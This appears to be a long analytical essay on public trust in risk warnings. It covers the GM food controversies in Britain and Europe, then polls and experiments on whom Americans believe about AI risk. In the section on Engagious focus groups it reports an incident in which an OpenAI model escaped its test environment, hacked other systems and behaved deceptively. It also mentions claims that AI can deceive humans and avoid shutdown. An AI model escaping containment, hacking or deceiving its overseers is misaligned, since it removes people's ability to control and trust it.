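In August 1998 Árpád Pusztai, a biochemist at the Rowett Research Institute in Aberdeen, said on television that rats fed GM potatoes had grown less and had weaker immune systems. He also said it was unfair to use the public as guinea pigs. He had not yet published his results. The institute supported him at first, but within days it suspended him and barred him from speaking to the press. It did not renew his contract.

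The story returned to the news in February 1999, when about twenty scientists from several countries publicly supported him. An analysis for the UK Parliament of press coverage between 10 and 21 February identified a group of "campaigning newspapers" that ran his case alongside stories about Monsanto, leaked reports and the science minister, Lord Sainsbury. In June the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, reviewed the evidence and found the experiments too flawed to support any conclusion. *The Lancet* published part of the data in October anyway, partly so that other scientists could judge it.

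Pusztai's critics were probably right about the potatoes. But most people could not assess an experiment on rats, and they could see that a scientist had raised an alarm and lost his job. By silencing him, the institute also made the later criticism look like part of a campaign against him. An open review in August, with Pusztai free to answer, would have reached the same scientific conclusion without giving that impression.

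### Monsanto's advertisements

Monsanto, the American company that had developed the GM soya, spent £1 million on newspaper advertisements in Britain in the summer of 1998. It aimed them at the "upper socio-economic segment" of society, according to edie's *Leaked memo shows “collapse of public support” for GM crops*. In a modestly worded heading, quoted by Reuters Events, Monsanto called food biotechnology "a matter of opinions" and said that readers should hear all of them. It also told readers how to contact its critics.

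This did not win over those critics. Soon after the campaign began, the journalist George Monbiot (1998), in *Counter Spun*, called it "a masterpiece of Machiavellian subterfuge" and treated its even-handedness as part of the trick. An audience that already suspects a speaker's motives can see candour as a tactic. In February 1999 the Advertising Standards Authority also ruled that the campaign had misled people about the testing of GM foods. Because the company had presented itself as open, the ruling damaged it more than it would have damaged an ordinary advertiser.

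Monsanto had hired Stan Greenberg, a pollster for Bill Clinton and Tony Blair, to follow public opinion. Someone leaked his analysis to the environmental group Greenpeace, and Monsanto confirmed it was genuine. McCarthy (1998) reported in *Public rejects genetically modified food* that the share of people who found GM food unacceptable had risen from 35 percent in 1997 to 44 percent before the summer and 51 percent after it. BioWorld gives the first figure as 38 percent, and dates the first poll to October 1997 and the last to September 1998. Greenberg wrote that a collapse in public support had "overwhelmed" the campaign.

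The polls show that the advertisements failed to stop the decline, but not that they caused it. Opinion was already moving the same way before they appeared, and that summer Britons also heard Pusztai's claims and an attack on GM food by the Prince of Wales. Greenberg found more support among politicians, with 70 percent of the members of Parliament he surveyed reacting positively to GM foods. Monsanto had aimed at influential people and may have done better with them than with the public, but no published figures compare their views before and after the campaign.

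### The British debate of 2003

In summer 2003 the British government sponsored a national debate called "GM Nation?". Volunteers and local councils held more than 600 meetings, and about 37,000 people returned questionnaires. Of these, 54 percent never wanted to see GM crops grown in Britain and 86 percent were unhappy about eating GM food. More than nine in ten thought that profit, not the public interest, was driving the technology.

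People who spend a summer evening discussing GM crops are likely to have strong views already. Shortly afterward, an independent evaluation team commissioned a survey of 1,363 people. The team included Nick Pidgeon and Wouter Poortinga, the psychologists who had studied British trust in GM regulation. About 36 percent of respondents opposed GM food and 13 percent supported it, while most of the rest were undecided or had mixed feelings. The questions differed, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but public opposition was clearly weaker than the questionnaires suggested.

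The organisers had expected this problem, so they also recruited 77 people with no known involvement in the issue. These people met in small groups, spent two weeks finding out about GM crops and met again. They became more willing to accept some benefits, such as new medicines, but also more worried about the risks. This fits poorly with the deficit model, since learning more did not win them over. However, 77 people is a very small sample, and most of what they could read in 2003 came from a fierce public dispute.

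The government accepted that the public was uneasy, and in March 2004 it approved one variety of GM maize with conditions. The company that owned the variety withdrew it within weeks because the conditions made it unprofitable.

### Questions about genes, questions about institutions

For *Public Perceptions of Agricultural Biotechnologies in Europe* (2001), Marris, Wynne and colleagues held 55 focus groups with ordinary people in Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Spain, mostly in 1998 and 1999. Participants knew little about genetic modification and said so. One asked how it differed from grafting a plant in the garden. But their main worries were about why anyone needed GM crops, who had decided to develop them, whether regulators could stand up to large companies, and who would be responsible if something went wrong. These worries did not depend on mistakes about genes.

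The participants answered these questions mostly from what they knew of how institutions had behaved before. They constantly brought up BSE, along with local cases such as water pollution from pig farms in Brittany. They thought BSE was typical, whereas officials tended to think of it as an exceptional disaster that had made the public lose trust in them. In the participants' experience, authorities denied uncertainty, acted only after a scandal and did not explain their decisions. The participants expected the same with GM food.

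Participants also took it for granted that nobody could foresee every effect of a new technology, and they distrusted institutions that claimed otherwise. Many preferred GM medicines to GM food partly for this reason. Medicines come with a leaflet that lists side effects, and doctors want to hear about new ones. Also, only patients take medicines, whereas everyone has to eat.

Focus groups show what arguments people use, not how many people hold them. Participants also generally became more hostile as the discussion went on, so the setting may have strengthened their doubts. Brian Wynne, one of the main authors, had drawn similar conclusions from his study of Cumbrian sheep farmers, so the two studies are not fully independent.

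A newer study, published by Philip Fernbach and colleagues in 2019, seems to point the other way. In its survey, 501 American adults rated their opposition to GM food and their own understanding of it, then answered 15 true-or-false questions on science, such as whether electrons are smaller than atoms. The stronger people's opposition, the lower they scored and the better they thought they understood GM food. The same pattern appeared for gene therapy, but not clearly for climate change.

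The headline is accurate about averages, but the relationship is modest. The published statistics imply a correlation of about –0.21 between opposition and scientific knowledge, so one accounts for only about 4 percent of the variation in the other. The correlation between opposition and self-rated understanding was a little stronger, at about 0.29. In France and Germany, opponents also rated their own understanding higher, but the link between opposition and lower test scores was not significant. A larger European survey did find that link in 20 of 25 countries.

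The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Fernbach's team asked about electrons and DNA, not about who regulates GM crops or how regulators behaved over BSE, so someone could fail the test and still have good reason to doubt a ministry. Their most striking result also concerns extreme opponents, whereas most people in the focus groups had mixed feelings and readily admitted their ignorance. In a follow-up survey, though, 73 percent of respondents gave food safety or health as their main reason for opposing GM food, and the result held among them. These people were making a claim that science can test, and most scientists think it is wrong. A genetics lesson might still not change their minds, since people who overestimate their knowledge have little reason to attend one.

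### Vermont's labels

Participants in the European focus groups wanted labels on GM food, partly because a label would show that producers had nothing to hide. Many American companies feared that shoppers would take a label as a warning. Vermont provided a test on 1 July 2016, when it became the first state to enforce mandatory labels. A federal law overrode Vermont's four weeks later, but many manufacturers had already changed their packaging.

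Jane Kolodinsky and Jayson Lusk (2018) compared surveys from Vermont and the rest of the country, before and after the labels appeared. They estimated that the labels reduced opposition to GM food in Vermont by 19 percent relative to the national trend. The comparison accounts for nationwide changes in opinion, but not for other events that happened only in Vermont. The survey questions also differed. Vermonters said whether they supported or opposed GM ingredients, while the national sample said how worried they were about GM food as a health hazard.

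The result is good evidence that plain labels did not frighten people, but weaker evidence about what reassured them, because Kolodinsky and Lusk's data can't distinguish between three possible explanations. A label gives shoppers control, as the veto did for Swedish towns. It may also suggest that a company is honest, and it shows people that they have been eating GM food for years without noticing any harm.

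### Why did the United States and Europe diverge?

American farmers adopted GM crops quickly, while the European Union approved no new GM products after April 1998, and its environment ministers made the halt semi-official in June 1999. The most popular explanation is trust: Europeans had just learned that officials were wrong about the risk of BSE in beef, and Americans had had no comparable shock from their own food regulators. The timing fits Britain well but Austria badly, because Austria had found no BSE in its cattle when more than a fifth of its voters signed a petition against genetic engineering in April 1997. Marris and colleagues also heard much the same arguments in all five countries they studied, however intense the local dispute was.

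Greater ignorance in Europe can't explain the difference either. When George Gaskell and colleagues compared the two publics in 1999, Europeans did better than Americans on textbook questions about genetics. A general European dislike of tampering with nature is also a weak explanation, because it would probably extend to medicine, and deep cultural values don't usually change in three years. *Biotechnology and the European public*, which reports a survey from November 1999, found that Europeans had become more opposed to GM food over the previous three years but still supported medical and environmental uses of biotechnology.

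Another explanation is that most Americans did not notice they were eating GM food. GM soya and maize went into unlabelled processed food, and in surveys by Rutgers University in the early 2000s only about a quarter to a third of Americans thought they had ever eaten any. Yet when asked for their views in Fernbach's survey, 91 percent expressed at least some opposition, and the Pew Research Center had found that only 37 percent of the American public thought GM food safe, compared with 88 percent of scientists. On this evidence, the two continents differed more in what their shops and governments did than in what their people thought.

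Institutions help explain why GM products fared differently in America and Europe. American agencies decided in 1986 to regulate them under existing laws, while Europe wrote special laws in 1990 that gave each national government a say in approvals, so a few reluctant governments could delay approval for all of Europe. European supermarkets competed by promising to keep GM ingredients out of their own brands, so GM foods nearly disappeared from the shelves even though the public's preference against them was only moderate. Money may also have mattered. The economists Gregory Graff and David Zilberman argued that European chemical companies had less to gain from GM crops, which threatened their pesticide sales.

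Official reassurance probably failed in Europe because of distrust, and the rules and the supermarkets explain why that failure kept the products out. But no survey followed comparable Americans and Europeans from before 1996, so it's impossible to say how much each factor contributed.

### Asilomar after fifty years

In February 2025, about 300 people gathered at Asilomar for the anniversary of the 1975 meeting. They began on the beach with a symbolic burial of the original meeting (Cohen, 2025, *Fifty years after ‘Asilomar,’ scientists meet again to debate biotech’s modern-day threats*). The historian Luis Campos, one of the organisers, told them that people remember 1975 in three incompatible ways: as a model of responsible self-government, as a needless disruption of good science, and as an elite's attempt to avoid outside control (Cernea Clark, 2025, *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*).

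The first version is the most familiar. *Taking responsibility* (Hurlbut, 2025) observes that people cite the meeting as proof that scientists can win public trust by governing themselves. The events of 1976 and 1977 don't support this claim very well. If people had trusted the scientists to regulate themselves, they would not have needed a citizens' board in Cambridge or 16 bills in Congress. Public alarm faded after outsiders had examined the research and years had passed without an accident.

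Some scientists now share part of this criticism. The virologist Michael Imperiale told Michigan Public that leaving the decision to experts was appropriate in 1975, when very few people could do the work, but that researchers should no longer decide alone. The organisers in 2025 therefore invited social scientists, policymakers, activists, artists and members of Indigenous communities. About a fifth of the participants were young researchers.

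The group was too varied to agree on a single statement. Instead, it produced 27 "entreaties", each of which needed the support of only a tenth of the participants. They covered biological weapons, which the 1975 organisers had left out. But Cobb, who took part, noticed that participants did not debate the genetic modification of human embryos and said little about experiments that make viruses more dangerous, although this meeting's organisers had specifically proposed discussing them.

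## Whom does the public believe about AI risk?

The biologists who asked for a pause in 1974 mostly worked in universities, whereas many of the best-known warnings about AI come from people who run the companies building it and have a great deal of money at stake. Polls from 2025 and 2026 show that most Americans distrust these executives but worry about much the same dangers the executives warn about.

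### How many people fear a catastrophe?

About a quarter to three-quarters of Americans fear that AI could wipe out humanity, depending on what pollsters ask. When YouGov asked 20,810 adults in April 2023 about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race", 19 percent were very concerned and 27 percent somewhat concerned. In September 2026, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) found that 38 percent were very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

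Other pollsters asked how likely a catastrophe was. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters by the magazine The Argument. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports a Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults, and *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) gives the same headline figure.

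| Poll | What people had to judge | Result |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 2023 | Their concern that AI will end the human race | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| The Argument, 29 May to 3 June 2026 | Whether AI is likely to make humanity extinct | 27% said it was likely |
| Politico, September 2026 | The chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity | About two-thirds said at least "moderate", including 17% who were "almost certain" |
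| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Their concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

The rise from 46 to 73 percent probably reflects some growth in fear, but it's impossible to say how much. The later question, unlike the earlier one, covered threats that humanity would survive. "Concerned" is also ambiguous, as a commenter on *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out. Some people may answer according to how probable the outcome is, and others according to how terrible it would be. Naming AI may also bring the danger to mind. In a separate survey, YouGov found only 41 percent concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, although that category includes AI.

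Most people also do not seem to treat this fear as a priority. In The Argument's poll, only 6 percent of voters put AI among their two most important issues. The 27 percent of voters who thought extinction was likely consisted of 25 percent who left AI off their list and only about 2 percent who included it. Perhaps those who left it off thought that voting could not reduce the risk, or had never considered the question until a pollster asked.

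People also worry more about humans using AI to do harm than about AI agents acting on their own, the danger that AI researchers have made famous. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 52 percent were more concerned about the first and 33 percent about the second. Still, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from the same month, found that most Americans worried about AI acting on its own, though they wanted to slow development, not stop it. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an October poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC in which 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast and about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

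### Executives, officials, journalists and academics

In a Quinnipiac poll, 3 percent of Americans had a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, 21 percent had some, 29 percent had "not so much" and 45 percent had none. Johnson (2026), in *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms*, writes that most voters do not trust these leaders to make decisions in society's best interests, which is a doubt about their benevolence. Hale (2026), in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*, reports similar feelings in Britain, where three in five people are not fans of the AI giants.

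Many Americans think AI companies have useful aims as well as selfish ones. In May, CBS News (2026) asked adults what AI companies and developers were trying to achieve. Seventy-eight percent thought they wanted to give themselves more power, and the same share thought they wanted to replace human workers. But 71 percent thought they wanted to advance science and medicine, and 68 percent thought they wanted to make tasks easier. With shares this large, many people must have said yes to both kinds of aim.

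University researchers do best when pollsters ask people to choose between sources. For Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a polling firm asked 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025 whom they trusted most for guidance on AI safety. AI researchers at universities came first, ahead of international bodies, AI researchers at non-profit organisations and independent technology journalists, while one in five respondents said they trusted nobody.

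The survey appears on the website of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, and respondents read descriptions of "expert-level" and "superhuman" AI that mentioned critics' warnings. People who scored higher on a quiz about AI's abilities saw more risk. But the quiz counted it as correct to say that AI can already deceive humans and act to avoid a shutdown, so anyone who had accepted the warnings would tend to do better on it.

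Findings from the media-analysis firm CARMA give this ranking some support. CARMA also found that academics were the most trusted source on AI and chief executives were among the least trusted, even though executives made up almost half of the commentators in news coverage.

Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) seems to give a different order, but the survey question was about who would *use* AI responsibly. Net trust, the share who trust a group minus the share who don't, was –14 for AI companies, –18 for large technology companies and –22 for news organisations. The federal government also ranked below the AI companies. A newspaper that publishes machine-written articles might do badly on this question and still report reliably on what AI companies are doing.

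People want officials to act on AI but doubt that they will do it well. About two-thirds of Americans told CBS News in May that government policy probably or certainly would not ensure appropriate use of AI, and 67 percent disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI in the October AP-NORC poll. Yet 86 percent in the Quinnipiac poll wanted to make AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. The word "independent" may account for part of that support. Some other countries have more trust in government, however. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which draws on surveys from more than 30 countries, finds that trust in one's own government to regulate AI is highest in Southeast Asia.

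### AI scientists compared with other scientists

AI scientists scored lower than both climate scientists and scientists in general on the Annenberg Public Policy Center's rubric, so coming first in a list doesn't mean that AI researchers are popular. Walter and colleagues collected the answers from national samples of between 1,538 and 1,716 adults. The table shows a selection of the scores on a scale from 1 to 5, where higher is always more favourable.

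| Item | AI science, February 2025 | Science in general, February 2025 | Climate science, November 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |
| Benefit me | 3.34 | 3.88 | 3.29 |

Walter and colleagues attribute the poor result mainly to a fear of unintended consequences, on which AI got its lowest score in both 2024 and 2025. The figures support distrust of AI scientists as an explanation about as well. Science in general also scored fairly low on unintended consequences, and the gap between it and AI science was slightly wider on trustworthiness (0.59) than on consequences (0.52). The gap on competence was only 0.26. Americans seem to doubt the motives and values of AI scientists much more than their skill, a stronger form of the pattern Fiske and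 Dupree found for scientists as a whole.

Some respondents may have taken "AI scientists" to mean professors, and others the staff of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The other polls suggest that this distinction makes a large difference to trust. The scores hardly changed between 2024 and 2025, even though more Americans were starting to use AI, so familiarity had not yet made them think better of the people who build it.

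### Believing a warning from someone you distrust

Seventy-four percent of Quinnipiac's respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 73 percent were concerned about a threat to human survival. Because these shares add up to 147 percent, at least 47 percent of respondents must have held both views. So at least 64 percent of the people concerned about human survival distrust the executives who have been warning about it.

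One reason is that many people did not get their concern about AI from executives. In April 2023, almost half of Americans already had some concern that AI could end the human race, and they could have picked it up from films, journalists or academics. If so, distrusting a chief executive gives them no reason to drop it.

Other people fear AI partly because they distrust those developing it. An executive who warns about AI also manages the hazard, so people who are asked whether they trust the executive may have either role in mind. Someone who thinks a company mainly wants power will expect it to take risks with safety. In the Bryson Gillette survey, 30 percent of those who were very concerned about AI's long-term impact trusted nobody for guidance on safety, compared with about 20 percent of all adults. This is consistent with distrust contributing to fear, but it doesn't show which came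 first.

A warning that seems to go against an executive's own interest can also persuade people who distrust the executive, but only if they believe the warning is bad for business, and some don't. In the Politico poll, 26 percent thought AI leaders were talking about existential risk as a marketing stunt.

The poll shows that open cynicism about the warnings was a minority view in September 2026, when they were getting heavy news coverage. Landymore goes too far in taking the low figure as a sign that "the public is buying what AI leaders are saying". The other 74 percent could include people who had no opinion of the leaders' motives and people who believed in the danger for reasons of their own. A respondent could also have thought the warning was both a stunt and true.

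### Liberals and conservatives

In early 2025, people's opinions of AI scientists depended very little on their politics. Liberals rated AI scientists more favourably than conservatives, but by only 0.28 of a point on Annenberg's five-point scale, down from 0.48 a year earlier. The gap was 0.85 for scientists in general and 1.32 for climate scientists. Ideology accounted for 2 percent of the variation in views of AI science, compared with 31 percent for climate science.

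Fear of AI has become more political, at least on one measure. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, conservatives were slightly more concerned than liberals in 2023. Liberals have since become much more worried, while conservatives' concern has hardly changed.

| Question | Liberals or Democratic side | Conservatives or Republican side |
|---|---|---|
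| Concerned about AI ending humanity, 2023 (YouGov) | 42% | 45% |
| The same concern, most recent figure (YouGov) | 61% | 44% |
| At least a moderate chance that AI destroys humanity, September 2026 (Politico, by 2024 vote) | 70% | 60% |
| AI is advanced enough that we should pause development, September 2026 (Politico, by 2024 vote) | 58% | 44% |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI, June and July 2026 (Annenberg, by party) | 80% | 58% |

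The last row comes from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 adults, nearly all of whom had also been surveyed a few months earlier. The gap between the parties on regulation was 24 points in the spring and 22 in the summer. Opposition to having new data centres nearby rose from 39 to 54 percent among Republicans and from 57 to 69 percent among Democrats.

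YouGov's figures might partly reflect who is in power. A Democrat was president in 2023, and liberals may have become more worried since then as they lost confidence in the people in charge. No experiment has tested this explanation. President Trump opposes a slowdown because he thinks it would give China an advantage, but Republicans as a group have not adopted his view, since more than half say the government has done too little. The AP-NORC poll found that few Americans thought either party was better at handling AI.

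The Annenberg and YouGov results are compatible. Liberals had a slightly better opinion of AI scientists in 2025, and many liberals would have heard a warning about AI if they had listened to those scientists.

### The warnings of September 2026

For several years, people had been leaving AI companies to warn about the technology. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, resigned from Google in 2023 and put the chance that AI would destroy humanity at 10 to 50 percent. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. The writer Scott Alexander lists these and other cases in his blog post *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026).

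In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, probably giving up millions of dollars in shares. He accused the company of "gambling with our lives". In his resignation post, he wrote that the people building AI sincerely thought it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt" (quoted in Serazio, 2026, *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*). Within days Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published an essay calling on the leading American AI companies to cooperate in slowing down. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed it.

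The two men were in very different positions when they asked the public to believe them. Coxon had just left the company and was worse off for it. Amodei still ran a company that, like OpenAI, was considering going public at a valuation of around a trillion dollars.

### Does doom sell the product?

Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, argues that talk of extinction works as advertising for AI companies. In his view, they have to persuade investors and customers that their product is extraordinarily powerful, and the claim that it could end civilisation helps them do so. If it can do that, he writes, "it can surely handle some work emails". He points out that Musk and others called for a halt in an open letter in March 2023, and that hundreds of billions of dollars of further investment followed.

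Serazio says that the risks can be real and that the warnings are part of the sale "intentional or not". He does not accuse anyone of lying, and his claim about the effect of the warnings could be true even if Coxon and Amodei were sincere.

Alexander replies to cruder versions of the charge: that doom is hype, that companies want to distract people from harms such as plagiarism, and that they want regulation only large companies could satisfy. He calls all of these "clearly false". The polls provide some evidence on each, and it is more mixed than his verdict implies.

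The warnings don't seem to be working as advertising to ordinary people. In the Quinnipiac poll, 53 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47 percent wanted companies to slow down. But a poll of the public cannot show whether investors found the warnings frightening or exciting. Testing Serazio's claim would require measuring what investors or business customers do after hearing a warning.

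If the aim was to distract people from everyday harms, it has failed. Annenberg found that 69 percent expected AI to have a negative impact on privacy over the next ten years, and 58 percent expected the same for jobs. The theory about regulation is harder to dismiss, because large majorities support safety standards and a rule that costs every developer the same amount hurts small developers more. But a rule can be needed even if a company gains from it, so this possible benefit is a reason to examine a proposed rule closely rather than reject it.

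### Evidence of sincerity

Alexander's best evidence is what Amodei said before he had anything to sell. In October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and while he worked outside the technology industry, Amodei took part in a long recorded discussion about the dangers of superintelligence. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he feared a race in which companies would neglect safety and hoped they would cooperate. He proposed much the same thing in 2026.

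That year Amodei also hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested that OpenAI build a coalition of laboratories to avoid an arms race. Hedley later told the *New Yorker* that the company's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to how to raise more money. If Hedley remembers correctly, Brockman did not understand how such a coalition would help OpenAI beat its competitors. That reaction does not fit a plan to use fear as marketing.

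This is strong evidence that Amodei did not invent his views to sell shares. It is weaker evidence about the timing and emphasis of what he says now, because a chief executive can hold a belief for thirteen years and still choose to publicise it when it is useful. The resignations don't have this weakness, because Coxon probably gave up money by leaving and Kokotajlo risked losing it by refusing to sign. These costly signals make it hard to believe that either man was pretending. Coxon's post is also testimony about his former colleagues, whom he had heard talking in private.

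None of this shows that the warnings are correct. People who believed early on that AI would become enormously powerful were more likely to join or found AI companies, so these companies may be full of sincere people who share the same mistake. Equally, proof that every executive was exaggerating for money would not make the danger any smaller. Listeners would only have to disregard the executives' statements and look for other evidence.

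The same applies to reassurance. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, says he isn't worried, and Alexander notes that LeCun runs a $3 billion AI company. His role there is a reason to give his statement less weight, but he could still be right.

### What do other researchers think?

If researchers with no financial stake in AI agreed that it is dangerous, that would be evidence of the danger, because money could not explain their agreement. Alexander claims that experts outside the companies are "just as concerned" as those inside. He cites Hinton and Bengio and says that neither was affiliated with a major AI company, but Hinton worked for Google until he resigned to speak freely. Two examples also can't show how common an opinion is, so the argument depends mainly on surveys.

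The best-known surveys of AI researchers come from AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley that focuses on existential risk. Its lead researcher, Katja Grace, ran them in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to the organisation's *FAQ*. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues for predictions (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). An earlier version of the paper (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported that between 38 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. In the 2024 survey, according to Alexander, more than half of 1,580 researchers gave such an outcome at least a 10 percent chance, and 72 percent wanted AI safety research to be given higher priority.

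A survey from University College London gives a very different impression. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed answers from 4,260 researchers in June and July 2024 to an open question about the one thing that worried them most. They sorted the answers into categories.

| | AI Impacts, October 2023 | UCL, June and July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
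| Respondents | 2,778 authors from leading AI venues | 4,260 authors of AI preprints |
| Task | Give a probability for extinction or a similarly bad outcome | Name the one thing that worries you most about AI |
| Result | 38–51% gave at least a 10% chance | 3% named existential risk |

The most common worries in the UCL survey were malicious use (10.6 percent), misuse (9.9 percent), misinformation (8.8 percent) and jobs (7.1 percent). Another 4 percent named alignment and control, the problem of keeping AI systems in line with human values. Many people would count this as part of the same danger, but the two categories together come to no more than about 7 percent. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that most researchers see AI as a "normal technology", and that the debate should move from speculative risks to harms that already concern the public.

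The surveys don't contradict each other, because one measures how likely researchers think a disaster is and the other measures which risks they put first. A researcher who sees a 10 percent chance of catastrophe and is certain that AI will spread misinformation could reasonably put misinformation first. Still, anyone who took a 10 percent chance of human extinction seriously would probably struggle to rank anything above it. Some researchers may have given a number only because the form required one, or may think the danger lies far in the future. Others may have been thinking of the milder part of the AI Impacts question, which covers "severe disempowerment" as well as extinction. Voters in The Argument's poll gave a similar pair of answers, saying extinction was likely but ranking other issues higher.

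Each team chose a question that suited its interests. The UCL researchers object that asking for probabilities treats respondents as if they had special knowledge of the future, and hides how much they disagree. The first objection is fair, since skill at training neural networks isn't skill at forecasting. The second is weaker, because the spread of the probabilities measures disagreement. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who regretted taking part in the AI Impacts survey, told Scientific American for *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the survey encouraged speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Grace answered that at least one survey should establish whether most AI researchers think existential risk is a concern.

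The UCL question is limited too, because its results don't show anyone's second-greatest worry. The response rate was also low. The researchers emailed 99,516 authors and report that 7.6 percent responded, but that counts everyone who started the survey. The 4,260 responses they analysed are about 4 percent of the number of people they contacted, and people with strong opinions about AI may have been more likely to reply.

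O'Donovan and colleagues also found that 87 percent of researchers thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57 percent of the British public in an official survey from 2023. Many researchers still see high risks. The paper cites a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues, in which 41 percent saw both high risks and high benefits, about twice the share among the public.

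The surveys support a limited version of Alexander's argument. Many researchers in universities think a catastrophe is possible, so the idea did not come from company marketing departments. But nearly half of those in the 2024 survey put the chance below 10 percent, and few researchers in the UCL survey treated it as their main worry. These views are much less alarming than Kokotajlo's estimate of about 80 percent or Coxon's fear that everyone could be dead by 2030. The surveys are also weaker evidence than they appear, because the thousands of researchers in them read the same papers and work in the same field, so their opinions are not independent.

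All these answers date from 2023 and 2024, before the events that prompted the warnings of September 2026. In a new survey, the same researchers could give a probability, a date and a ranking of their worries. The results could also show whether those who own shares in AI companies answer differently from those who don't.

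## In AI risk messages, does the messenger matter more than the message?

Polls can show whom people say they trust about AI, but not whether a warning changes more minds when it comes from a professor than from a chief executive. Testing that requires an experiment that keeps the warning the same and changes only the speaker, and very few researchers have run one. Most tests of AI risk messages have varied the words and left out the speaker, and several others changed both at once. In the clearest comparison so far, the message mattered far more than the messenger, but the two messengers were hard to tell apart.

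### Quoting executives or describing an incident

In July and August 2026 the consultancy Engagious ran two rounds of focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In these dial tests, participants turned a dial as they listened to a script to show how they felt about each part. The script began with present problems such as job losses and harm to children, moved on to catastrophic risks, and ended with six proposals for regulation, including government testing and a "kill switch".

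In the first round of dial tests, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to worry about a catastrophe. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (Engagious, 2026) reports that liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. For the second round, the firm replaced the executives' warnings with the story of the Hugging Face incident, named after a company that hosts AI models. In that incident, an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked others and behaved deceptively. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Both conservatives and liberals now found catastrophic risks plausible.

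The consultancy changed other parts of the script at the same time. It dropped the argument that AI makes people dumber, which had failed because users did not think it was true of themselves, and argued instead that AI is dehumanising. It also added an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction. Focus groups are small, Engagious gives no participant numbers or dial scores, and the August groups may have been easier to persuade.

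Even without those problems, the comparison would not isolate the effect of the messenger. Participants heard a script that used the executives' fear as evidence; they did not watch Musk or Amodei speak. A listener who distrusts the executives has little reason to accept that evidence. The story of the incident describes a real event, so a listener can accept it without trusting anyone who runs an AI company, if they believe the story is accurate. Conservatives may therefore have responded to the removal of three names they distrusted, to the addition of a concrete event, or to both.

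Support for AI policies may also depend less on fear of catastrophe than campaigners assume. In the first round, participants supported the six proposals whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. Conservatives were more willing to accept specific rules than "more regulation" in general, and some liberals doubted that the government could enforce the rules competently.

### The same claim from different sources

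An experiment has to vary the messenger and the message independently to separate their effects. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) did this in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* with 2,142 Americans recruited online. One text described how AI could cut energy use in buildings, and another how AI's own demand for electricity could rival that of whole countries. Half of each text's readers saw it attributed to scientists, and half to a news article. A control group read nothing.

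Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from –100 (negative) to +100 (positive). The control group averaged 8.5. The table shows how far each version moved ratings from that average.

| Text | Attributed to scientists | Attributed to a news article |
|---|---|---|
| AI saves energy | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| AI uses too much energy | –28.4 | –30.4 |

Changing the message moved average belief by about 50 points, while changing the messenger moved it by at most 2. Support for stricter environmental rules on AI companies rose by only 5.4 points after the negative text. The messenger made a significant difference to only one outcome, how much people preferred an AI-enabled fridge to an ordinary one. Since the researchers measured about 14 outcomes, this result could easily be chance.

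These figures exaggerate the advantage of the message, because the study compared opposite messages but nearly identical messengers. The texts named nobody, and the two versions of the positive text differed by only a few words, such as "a recent scientific study" in one and "a recent news article" in the other. The article was about scientific research, so readers of both versions could reasonably credit the same scientists. In the 1951 Yale experiment, by contrast, almost every student trusted Oppenheimer and almost none trusted Pravda. Brodeur and colleagues have shown that a slight difference in source has little effect on belief, but they did not test sources as different as a chief executive and a professor.

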